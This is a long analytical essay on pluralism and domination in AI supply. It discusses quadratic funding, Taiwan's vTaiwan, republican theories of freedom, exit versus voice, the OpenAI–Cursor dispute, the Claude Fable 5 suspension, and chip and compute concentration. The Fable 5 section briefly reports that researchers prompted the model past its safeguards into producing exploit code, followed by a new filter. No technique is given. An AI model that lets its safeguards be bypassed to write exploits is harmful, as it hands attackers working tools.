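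The causal claim is less convincing. Siddarth and colleagues list search engines and social networks among the technologies that grew out of more cooperative traditions, yet Google and Facebook became dominant companies. They blame much of the later harm on advertising and automated optimisation, which may explain how the companies used their power but not how they acquired it. High fixed costs and users' tendency to join the service everyone else uses can concentrate an industry whatever its founders want. A funder who moved money from general intelligence to collaborative tools might therefore get better tools, but from equally dominant suppliers.

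### Quadratic funding

Free software and open medical data benefit many people a little, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Weyl, the economist Zoë Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, designed quadratic funding to deal with this. People give money to the projects they like, and a central fund adds a subsidy. If the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

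(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 produce 100² dollars, or $10,000, of which the fund supplies $9,900. The fund adds nothing to a single gift of $100.

Multiplying out the square gives the sum of the gifts plus 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for each pair of donors i and j. The second part is the subsidy, so the fund in effect pays for agreement between pairs of people. If a hundred donors give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and at $2 a pair the subsidy is $9,900.

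In theory, the rule also leads selfish donors to fund the project up to the point that is best for the group. In the example, one more cent from any donor adds about a dollar to the project's funding. A donor will give that cent if the extra dollar of spending is worth at least a cent to her. Donations therefore stop when the extra dollar is worth exactly a cent to each of the 100 donors, or $1 to the group, which is what it costs.

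This result requires donors to act independently. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, warns that even two people who collude can extract an unlimited amount. Suppose they invent a project and each give it $1 million. The formula awards it (1,000 + 1,000)² dollars, or $4 million, so they profit by $2 million. If they double their gifts, they double their profit. A real fund has limited money, but colluders can still take most of it from honest projects. One person with 100 fake accounts could turn $100 into $10,000.

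Friends can exploit the rule without meaning to. Weyl points out that people who care about one another already have a reason to pay for things that benefit the group, so they need less encouragement from the subsidy. He proposes reducing it for gifts from people who are socially close.

Buterin's fix uses the gifts themselves to estimate how close two donors are. For each pair, one version of his pairwise formula adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) across every project they both support. It then multiplies the pair's subsidy by M/(M + S), where S is that total and M is a fixed amount. If M is $10, two strangers who each give $1 to one common project generate a subsidy of about $1.82 instead of $2. The two colluders with $1 million each generate just under $20 instead of $2 million. A hundred strangers who each give $1 to one project and have no other projects in common still raise $9,100 for it.

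But the person with 100 fake accounts still has 4,950 pairs. With large enough gifts, each pair can yield nearly $20, or almost $99,000 in all. As Buterin acknowledges, an attacker's gain grows with the square of the number of accounts, so the fund still needs a reliable way to tell real people from fake accounts. The repair also penalises honest cooperation. If nurses support the same ten projects because they work in the same hospital, the formula treats them much like colluders.

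Quadratic funding could help a public body choose which open models or datasets to support. However, it divides money already in a fund and gives donors no control over a company that declines to contribute.

### Taiwan's experience

Taiwan has gone further than any other country in trying these ideas in government. In 2014, students occupied its parliament to protest a trade agreement with China, and a group of volunteer programmers called g0v supported them with online tools. Tang, a member of g0v, joined the cabinet two years later. The group usually copied a government website, improved it and published the new version at an address with a zero in place of the letter "o". Ministries adopted some of the results. This approach combined exit with voice, because the volunteers built an alternative and then persuaded the government to use it.

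The vTaiwan project used a program named Polis to discuss new laws. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements that every group supports, much as Weyl recommends in his fourth principle.

In 2015 vTaiwan discussed the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents, but both sides agreed on matters such as insurance, registration and professional licences for drivers. The government wrote rules along these lines, which also let ordinary taxis compete through apps. After parliament sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later with licensed rental-car companies as partners. The discussion helped settle the rules, but the government needed its ordinary legal powers to enforce them on Uber.

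vTaiwan's discussion of online alcohol sales did not lead to a new law. Chris Horton described the case in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, a 2018 article for MIT Technology Review. About 450 people took part in 2016, after years of deadlock between sellers and groups worried about children. They recommended payment by credit card and collection from convenience stores. The government put these proposals into a bill, but parliament did not pass it, and online sales were still illegal years later. Horton reported that about 80 per cent of vTaiwan's 26 cases had led to government action. But he also quoted a criticism from Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, that the government had no duty to heed the discussions.

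A later exercise concerned AI more directly. Tang says that in 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and brought about 450 of them together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. A law passed that July included both measures.

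Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens had taken part in vTaiwan or Join, a larger official platform. This figure may overstate how many people deliberated, because Join handles petitions, and signing a petition takes much less effort than working out a compromise. Taiwan's record is good evidence that software can help a willing government find agreement, but weak evidence about what it can do when a government or company is unwilling.

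A company that consults the public also keeps the final decision. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced how that model behaved but could not make the company use their principles in its products.

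### Scores for developers

In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) defines AI pluralism as the degree to which affected people can shape a system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. He tries to measure this with an AI Pluralism Index, which gives equal weight to four "pillars": participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Developers earn credit only for practices that leave public evidence, such as an advisory board's minutes or an independent audit.

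Each indicator is scored from 0 to 1, and partial evidence usually earns 0.5. Counts, such as the number of supported languages, go through a logarithmic formula so that very large numbers don't dominate the result. The overall score is the average of the four pillars. Because much of the evidence is missing, Mushkani calculates the score in different ways. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators, and a developer has evidence for four of them, with scores totaling 2. The "known-only" score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. The "evidence" score counts the six unknown indicators as 0, which gives 0.2. An optimistic score counts them as 1, which gives 0.8.

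In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with evidence for about 40 per cent of the indicators. Anthropic scored 0.20, with evidence for about 28 per cent of them. BigScience, the large volunteer collaboration that built BLOOM, scored about 0.14, which is surprising for a measure of pluralism. Mushkani acknowledges that the index may favour well-resourced companies and undercount community projects.

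The rankings are also very uncertain. A developer's lowest and highest possible scores differ by its share of missing evidence, which is about 0.6 for OpenAI and more for everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two ranges that wide must overlap, so the missing evidence could reverse the order of any two developers. Mushkani sensibly calls the results a baseline and recommends that buyers use the underlying indicators as a checklist.

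The hospital network could use that checklist to ask a supplier for an appeals procedure or a record of past failures. But a high score does not amount to control, because a developer can earn credit for public participation by publishing its reasons for rejecting what people asked for. Critics can use that record, but the people consulted may still be unable to change the decision.

### AI as a fourth power

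Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are now among the powers that need checks. They divide society into people, the state and enterprises, and add AI as a fourth actor. They count a system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily override it. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood.

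They distinguish five kinds of power. Economic power controls resources, epistemic power controls data and what people accept as fact, and narrative power shapes how people interpret those facts. Authoritative power depends on consent, and physical power depends on force or control of movement. Drawing on the US Constitution, they propose a federal system with multiple centers of power, in which the four actors check one another.

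One of their examples fits the theory well. A British welfare department used an automated system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud. Front-line staff relied on its results, so claimants had no meaningful way to challenge them. Two other examples fit less well because the organisations that used the systems could override them. Amazon scrapped a hiring tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", and the British government abandoned an algorithm for school exam grades after public protests. Calling such a system a separate actor could make it harder to hold the organisation that used it responsible.

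Madison's checks also depend on officials who want to defend their own offices. A triage agent has no career to protect, so any check it placed on the hospital's managers might really come from the company that configured it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign universities and charities to the state, enterprises or the people, based on who funds them and whom they answer to. This simplifies the model, but it hides the independent associations that Weyl's principle of recognition is meant to protect.

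### Buterin's doubts

Buterin admires the programme and contributed to the book, but he thinks it groups very different claims under one label. A person can believe that voting rules should account for social ties without believing that creative work is better when many people collaborate. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the rest. Taiwan's success with Polis, for example, does not show that quadratic funding works.

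Buterin also notes that the writings on plurality describe the benefit of combining more perspectives but have no real notion of better and worse ideas. In the hospital network, every group could support a rule for ranking patients that is medically wrong. He suggests adding tools that reward accuracy, such as prediction markets, in which people lose money if their forecasts are wrong.

Another of his objections is that the principles favour sources of power that differ from the dominant ones, but people can disagree about which those are. Someone who thinks similar national governments run the world may welcome billionaires as an independent force, while someone who thinks billionaires run it may want more active governments. People can also disagree about whether a large AI company checks the state or the state checks the company. Buterin therefore treats plurality as a source of ideas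 that can supplement other political theories rather than replace them.

His last concern is that a small lead could grow. A 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent if both developers grow at the same constant percentage rate, but it can widen if that rate rises as they progress. Suppose each developer's growth per unit of time equals the square of its capability, and one starts at 1 while the other starts at 1.1. By the time the first reaches 10, the second has reached 110. Nobody knows whether AI development follows such a curve, but if it did, one of several nearly equal developers could quickly become dominant.

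Buterin thinks plurality has an answer in democratic funding of public goods and in property limits that would give the builder of something very powerful only partial ownership of it. This would address the concentration of ownership more directly than a consultation or a score could. But a government would have to enforce those limits against the leading developer, which would become harder the longer it waited.

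## When does a choice of suppliers free people from domination?

Limits on what a leading developer may own need a government willing to enforce them. A hospital that dislikes its supplier's terms can act more quickly by buying from someone else. Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, offers a way to judge how much switching achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's modern defenders, chiefly the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, understand political liberty as independence from arbitrary power. Its defenders disagree about how far the chance to leave secures that independence.

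### Freedom without a doorkeeper

Pettit called his ideal "anti-power" in 1996 and "non-domination" from 1997. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies it to AI, starting from the 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "With impunity and at will" means that the stronger party needs no permission and expects no penalty. "Certain choices" means that domination can be partial. For example, a supplier might dominate a hospital's choice of records system but have no power over whom the hospital hires.

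The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Republican philosophers think he is plainly unfree, because he lives as he likes only while the master allows it, and he will probably take care to keep the master in a good mood. They therefore reject the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference, which would count him as free.

Pettit gave a more careful argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), starting from Isaiah Berlin's comparison of freedom to open doors. Berlin held that a prisoner cannot free himself by giving up the wish to leave, so freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person does not want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can easily shut any door, but whom a person might flatter into keeping them open. He argues that if giving up the wish to leave cannot make someone free, flattering the doorkeeper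 cannot either.

One party can also interfere with another without dominating it. An alcoholic may ask a friend to lock the drinks cupboard. Similarly, a hospital may tell its supplier to stop the triage agent from recommending drugs. The supplier does not dominate the hospital by blocking these recommendations, as long as the hospital can withdraw the instruction.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference can explain these cases if it includes the probability of interference. On their view, a slave is less free the more likely the master is to interfere, so a master who almost certainly never will makes little difference. This is a serious objection when people can estimate the probability. A hospital that signs a five-year contract usually cannot estimate it, because the hospital does not know who will own the supplier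 in the third year.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, where an agent is something that can act intentionally on beliefs and desires. On that view, neither a market nor an algorithm that only carries out instructions can dominate anyone. Hamilton often writes of domination by algorithms, but his strongest examples are about the executives who direct them.

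### Dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness

The American political theorist Frank Lovett divides domination into three elements in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010):

- Dependence: how much it would cost the weaker party to leave the relationship, including the risks of leaving.
- Unequal power: how much more the stronger party can affect what the weaker one does than the reverse.
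- Arbitrariness: how far the stronger party can use its power free of effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about.

Domination requires dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness, and it becomes worse as any of them increases. Plural access mainly reduces dependence, because a customer with several possible suppliers can switch. It may also make power less unequal, since a customer who can credibly threaten to leave can bargain better. It does not directly reduce arbitrariness, because a supplier with many competitors may still change its terms overnight for every customer who stays.

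Lovett and Pettit understand arbitrariness differently. For Lovett, known and effective rules reduce it, whoever wrote them. A supplier's binding promise to give six months' notice before retiring a model would therefore make its power less arbitrary, even if customers had no part in drafting the promise. He accepts that a harsh rule can reduce arbitrariness and still be unjust for other reasons. In his later work, Pettit calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it. On his account the promise helps, but customers also need some way to contest it. The difference matters for AI because companies publish many rules about their own conduct but rarely share control over them.

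### The case for exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two main remedies exit and voice. Customers exit when they leave for a competitor, and they use voice when they try to change what the supplier does, usually by complaining. Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit.

Robert Taylor, an American political theorist, thinks republican theorists have also neglected exit. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) and *Exit Left* (2017), he argues that competitive markets protect people from arbitrary power much as the rule of law does. If there are many sellers and switching is easy, a seller who overcharges a buyer loses the sale, without the buyer having to prove a grievance or win a vote. Taylor applies the same reasoning to workers and their employers, and wants governments to make leaving a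 job easier, for example by helping workers retrain or move.

Exit is particularly useful to people with few allies. A rural clinic that would never persuade a large AI company to change its terms can still switch to another supplier. However, Taylor's argument depends on there being many sellers and on customers being able to leave easily. How nearly the AI industry meets those conditions depends on market shares and lock-in by AI agents.

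### The price of leaving

The imaginary hospital network can illustrate how much power switching costs give a supplier. All the figures are invented. The network pays $4 million a year, and rivals offer an equally good service at the same price. Switching would cost a one-time $6 million, because staff would have to move the records, test a new triage agent on old cases and learn to use it. The managers plan three years ahead.

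Suppose the supplier adds a burden worth $1.5 million a year, such as a price rise or extra paperwork. Over three years this costs $4.5 million, which is less than the cost of leaving, so the network stays. It leaves only if the burden exceeds $2 million a year, half its present bill. In general, the largest yearly burden the supplier can impose is

b + S/T

where S is the cost of switching, T is the number of years the customer plans ahead, and b is the yearly burden that the best rival would impose. In this example b is zero.

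Now suppose the network keeps its records in a standard format and has already tested a second triage agent. If leaving then costs only $600,000, the supplier can impose at most $200,000 a year in extra costs. It still owns the model and writes the terms, but its power over this customer has fallen by nine-tenths. Keeping the second agent ready might cost $500,000 a year. Managers who trust their supplier may see this as waste, but a republican would value it because the network no longer has to rely on that trust.

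The cost of switching also limits the harm a supplier can do by ending the contract, which would force the network to pay the $6 million whether it wanted to move or not. Cheaper switching reduces that harm, and so does notice. With two months' warning, staff can prepare the replacement instead of having to do triage on paper, as they would with two hours' warning.

Switching suppliers does not protect the network if every supplier imposes the same term. Suppose they all demand the right to train on patient records, and this costs the network $1.5 million a year. Then b is $1.5 million, and the network cannot reduce its burden below that amount by switching, even if switching is free. The suppliers are then limited only by the network's option to stop using AI. If the system is worth $5 million a year more to the network than paper, the suppliers can together impose a burden of nearly that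 much before the network gives it up. This limit rises as staff forget how to work without AI.

The people who can switch suppliers may also not be the people harmed by staying. Suppose one supplier demands a clause giving it the patient records. Complaints about the clause cost the network only $100,000 a year, though patients would together pay $3 million a year to avoid it. The managers have no financial reason to leave, even at the lower switching cost. A choice of suppliers protects the network's budget, but patients need a say in the decision or a law that protects their records.

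A single customer's departure is also a weak penalty. If the supplier's revenue is $8 billion a year, losing this network reduces it by 0.05 per cent. The option to leave restrains a supplier of that size only if many customers use it, or if the supplier expects them to.

### The case for voice

Hirschman began his book with the Nigerian railways, which served customers badly even though trucks competed with them over long distances. He concluded that competition had made matters worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had moved to trucks, while the railway could count on public money to cover its losses. In the hospital example, a teaching hospital with its own engineers might leave a poor supplier first, and small clinics would then be left without the customer best able to argue for them.

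Hirschman also saw that competition can absorb customers' discontent without correcting its cause. If several companies sell products with the same fault, unhappy customers may keep switching between them, hoping the next will be better. Each company loses some customers and gains others, so it has little reason to change. A single supplier would at least face all the complaints. Complaints still need some threat of exit behind them, because a supplier can ignore customers it knows will never leave.

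The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the argument that workers are free because they can resign. By that reasoning, she writes in *Private Government* (2017), Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), by Alex Gourevitch, describes nineteenth-century American labour reformers who complained that a worker could leave any particular employer but still had to work for some employer. They therefore wanted workers to own their workplaces. Their complaint applies to hospitals only if going without AI becomes as impractical as going without wages.

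Hamilton gives two reasons why leaving an online platform does not free a user. First, leaving is hard. Google gathers data through email and shared documents, so a person who wanted to avoid its targeted advertising might have to give up most of the internet, even at work. Second, people who leave still live under politicians and laws that the platform has helped to shape by influencing the users who remain. Better competition could weaken the first reason but not the second, because one person's exit does not change what her fellow voters see.

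Hamilton also describes how OpenAI blocked a man who had used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor. He grants that the decision may have been reasonable, but objects that a company voters had no control over decided a matter concerning an election.

Hamilton's remedies include explanations for recommendations, easier ways to override them, and public bodies people can appeal to. Because the companies operate across borders, he wants supranational institutions modelled on the European Union. Explanations and overrides give users some control, but the company that provides them can usually remove them. A company could not remove a supranational body, but that body would have great power of its own, and Hamilton says little about how the people subject to it would keep it in check.

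In 1996, Pettit listed three ways to reduce domination: protect the weak against the resources of the strong, regulate how the strong use those resources, or give the weak new resources. Making it easier to switch suppliers gives the weak a new resource. A law against training on patient records without consent would protect the weak. A duty to serve every customer on published terms, like that of an electricity utility, would regulate the strong and directly limit their ability to act arbitrarily.

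Releasing a model openly would give the weak a new resource, but Shevlane denies that it would give them any power over common standards. He concludes that sharing power over a controlled service requires putting the service under wider governance. Governments could set rules on who may use which capabilities, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Alternatively, independent civil society bodies could set the standards. He also suggests a central repository that would host many developers' models and apply consistent rules on access.

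This identifies what plural access leaves out, but the repository would itself be a doorkeeper, deciding who could use each model it hosted. Consistent rules would make its power less arbitrary in Lovett's sense. Pettit would also require that users and others affected have ways to challenge its decisions. Shevlane points out that controlled access could keep AI from governments that wanted it for political repression, and the same control could keep it from those governments' opponents.

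### Could the crowd dominate?

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the republican aim of ending domination through collective control is contradictory. To be free from domination by their government, citizens must be able to resist it together. But people who can together resist a government can also together overpower any individual among them, so each individual is subject either to the government or to everyone else.

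The objection applies even to groups whose members have never met, as long as they could combine. It therefore challenges pluralism in general. Dividing power among ten holders does not remove it, because the ten could still use it together. For example, ten AI suppliers could together refuse to serve a hospital, just as a single supplier could.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2018) restate the charge as a conflict between two requirements. The law must robustly protect each individual against interference, and the people must control, as a team, the state that makes and applies the law. They deny that this conflict defeats the republican ideal, properly understood. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) helps explain why a republican might think so. In it, he describes citizens exercising popular control through elections, courts, public debate and protest, under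 rules that also protect individuals. Citizens do not have to form a group with a will of its own for these institutions to work. Unorganised strangers cannot interfere at will, because they would first have to find one another and agree.

A critic can answer that the same point makes unorganised citizens powerless against their government, but the two cases differ somewhat. A constitution defines in advance what counts as an abuse of office, and courts and elections give citizens occasions to act on it together. People who want to attack one neighbour have no such public signal, and the police may arrest whoever begins. An unpopular minority is still in danger, because a shared prejudice can also bring a crowd together without much planning. Simpson's objection therefore weakens the claim that dispersal abolishes domination, but dispersal may still reduce it when the holders would find it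 hard to combine.

AI suppliers may find it easy to coordinate. Two companies can match their terms by reading each other's websites, without making any agreement that a competition authority could punish. A government with jurisdiction over every supplier could also send them all the same order. Customers who band together can abuse their power too. A purchasing association strong enough to force concessions from a giant supplier could ruin a small one, or exclude a hospital it disliked.

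### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's plan to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor is a fairly mild case. OpenAI announced the plan on 28 August 2026 and later abandoned it. The decision was OpenAI's alone, but a contract limited it. OpenAI said that it had a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed. It complained that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX, Cursor's new owner.

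OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a way to compete. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that, besides Anthropic's models, Cursor had Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. Cursor was also not obviously the weaker party. SpaceX had paid $60 billion for it, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the stock market valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion. By Lovett's test, OpenAI had some arbitrary power over Cursor but dominated it only slightly.

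Individual developers were in a weaker position because they were not parties to the contract. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), they could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. They would not have had to change tools, but each would have depended on OpenAI directly. They could also have switched to another model in Cursor or to another editor. For most of them, the planned cutoff would probably have meant extra work and some added expense.

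European law gave them little protection. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the European Union can switch providers with two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 providers may not charge them for switching. But nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover access to AI models, and The Next Web noted that they don't protect customers whose provider withdraws. In the hospital example, such rules would reduce the $6 million cost of moving but wouldn't give the network a right to stay with its provider.

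OpenAI relented in December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* observed that OpenAI had not explained its reversal and that the safeguards promised in the new agreement remained vague. The article also relayed unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. If those guesses are right, each side gave way because it had something to gain from the other. Developers benefited from the result but had no part in the negotiation, and they still do not know what would make OpenAI withdraw again.

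### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a harder case for defenders of exit, because a government exercised the power. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US Department of Commerce issued the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the order on 12 June and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had targeted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by suspending the model worldwide.

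Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model in a way that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published a detailed case to check it against.

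Users could fall back on other models, and few organisations could have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days since its launch. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about how much losing a model would harm a hospital that had used it for years, but better evidence about arbitrariness. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, which is close to what Lovett's third element requires.

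The lack of a stated reason mattered more because Anthropic and the US government had already quarrelled. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that relations broke down earlier that year, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No published evidence shows that the quarrel influenced the order, but when officials do not have to give reasons, a company that has offended them cannot tell whether it is being punished.

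More American suppliers would not have given foreign users much protection from this power. If a customer moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the same government could still issue the order. A customer abroad would need a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and that supplier's own government might have similar powers. Using both an American and a non-American supplier could still help, because two governments are less likely to cut off the same customer at the same time than one is to do so alone.

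Access returned after Anthropic and the government had worked together for two and a half weeks. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models and computing power for testing them. Anthropic had a say in how the dispute ended, but its users abroad had no formal say and received a slightly more restrictive model.

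Subscribers had only informal influence over Anthropic. A week after the model returned, the company planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through credits. It postponed the change until 12 July after complaints online, according to Android Authority (2026). The complaints kept the model in subscriptions for a few more days, but the company had no obligation to listen.

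Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive, since Americans could keep their access, but they could also make one easier to issue. The June order affected American customers, who could complain to their representatives in Congress. With nationality checks in place, a future order would affect only foreigners, who can't vote in American elections.

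## How divided is control of AI today, and how independent are its holders?

The argument for exit assumes that customers can choose among many sellers and switch easily. Customers come close to having this choice among AI models, since several companies sell models of similar quality and a new one takes the lead every few weeks. But one company designs most of the chips those models run on, and another manufactures nearly all of the best ones. AI companies also own shares in their rivals and rent machines to them, so counting companies overstates how many independent holders of power there are.

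### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one firm has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the score is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

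Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce that score. For 5,200 the result is about 1.9, so the market with one large firm and three small ones is roughly as concentrated as a market with two equally sized firms.

The index does not account for links between firms. If the four equal firms all rented their machines from one supplier, the market would still score 2,500. The index also describes a single moment, so a market whose leader has held a 70 per cent share for 20 years can score the same as one whose leader gained that share last month and may soon lose it. Nor does it measure how much a customer would have to pay to leave a firm.

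### Chips

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to January 2026 estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, account for most of the rest.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the theoretical peak speed of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Chip companies had sold about 20 million units' worth by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, made up almost 4 million of these. Nvidia's 60 per cent share and Google's 20 per cent give chip design a concentration score of at least 4,000, the same as a market of two and a half equal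 firms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, likewise calls the hardware layer "extremely concentrated".

Google's position may be getting stronger. Its partner Broadcom shipped 2 million units' worth of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is half as much as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Google is also starting to sell TPUs to others, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A second large seller of chips would give developers a real alternative to Nvidia.

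Buyers who switch from one AI chip designer to another usually still depend on TSMC, which makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and has most of its factories in Taiwan. TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. The main exception is Huawei, which relies largely on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits.

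Nvidia depends on its customers too. Two direct customers provided 39 per cent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to its filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia did not name them, and they may have been companies that assemble servers for others. Still, buyers of that size can bargain with Nvidia in a way that a university or hospital cannot.

### Owners and tenants

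Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 25 per cent and Meta about 11. If the other three split the remaining 35 per cent equally, the five would score about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and smaller owners would add little. An uneven split would raise the score somewhat, but it would probably still be well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

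That result is reassuring about the power of any one company, but not about the power of the US government. All five companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the government whose order led to the Fable 5 suspension can also give orders to the owners of 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Over the previous year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is probably substantial, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But Epoch doubts that smuggled chips add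 up to the millions that China would need to close much of the gap.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main source of computing power |
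|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |

If these five developers were the whole market, they would score about 2,200. If the market is all the AI chips in operation, which Epoch estimates at roughly 16 million units' worth, each developer has between 4 and 11 per cent, and together they add only a little over 300 points to the score. The first figure is more useful for asking who could train the next frontier model, and the second for asking who could run an AI system at all.

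The gap between these two markets may close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that these five probably used less than half of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller language models, scientific models and software that recommends posts and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, but they were growing faster than everyone else. If two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. The two companies may well be unable to afford such growth, but Epoch considers them the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in chip rental prices during early 2026, which smaller tenants also had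 to pay.

Cloud customers also find it hard to switch providers. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published its final decision on business cloud computing of all kinds, not only AI. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending, and those two shares alone give a concentration score of at least 1,800. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. This doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers have no reason to move, but the authority also found technical obstacles and fees that made leaving expensive.

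### Frequent changes of leader

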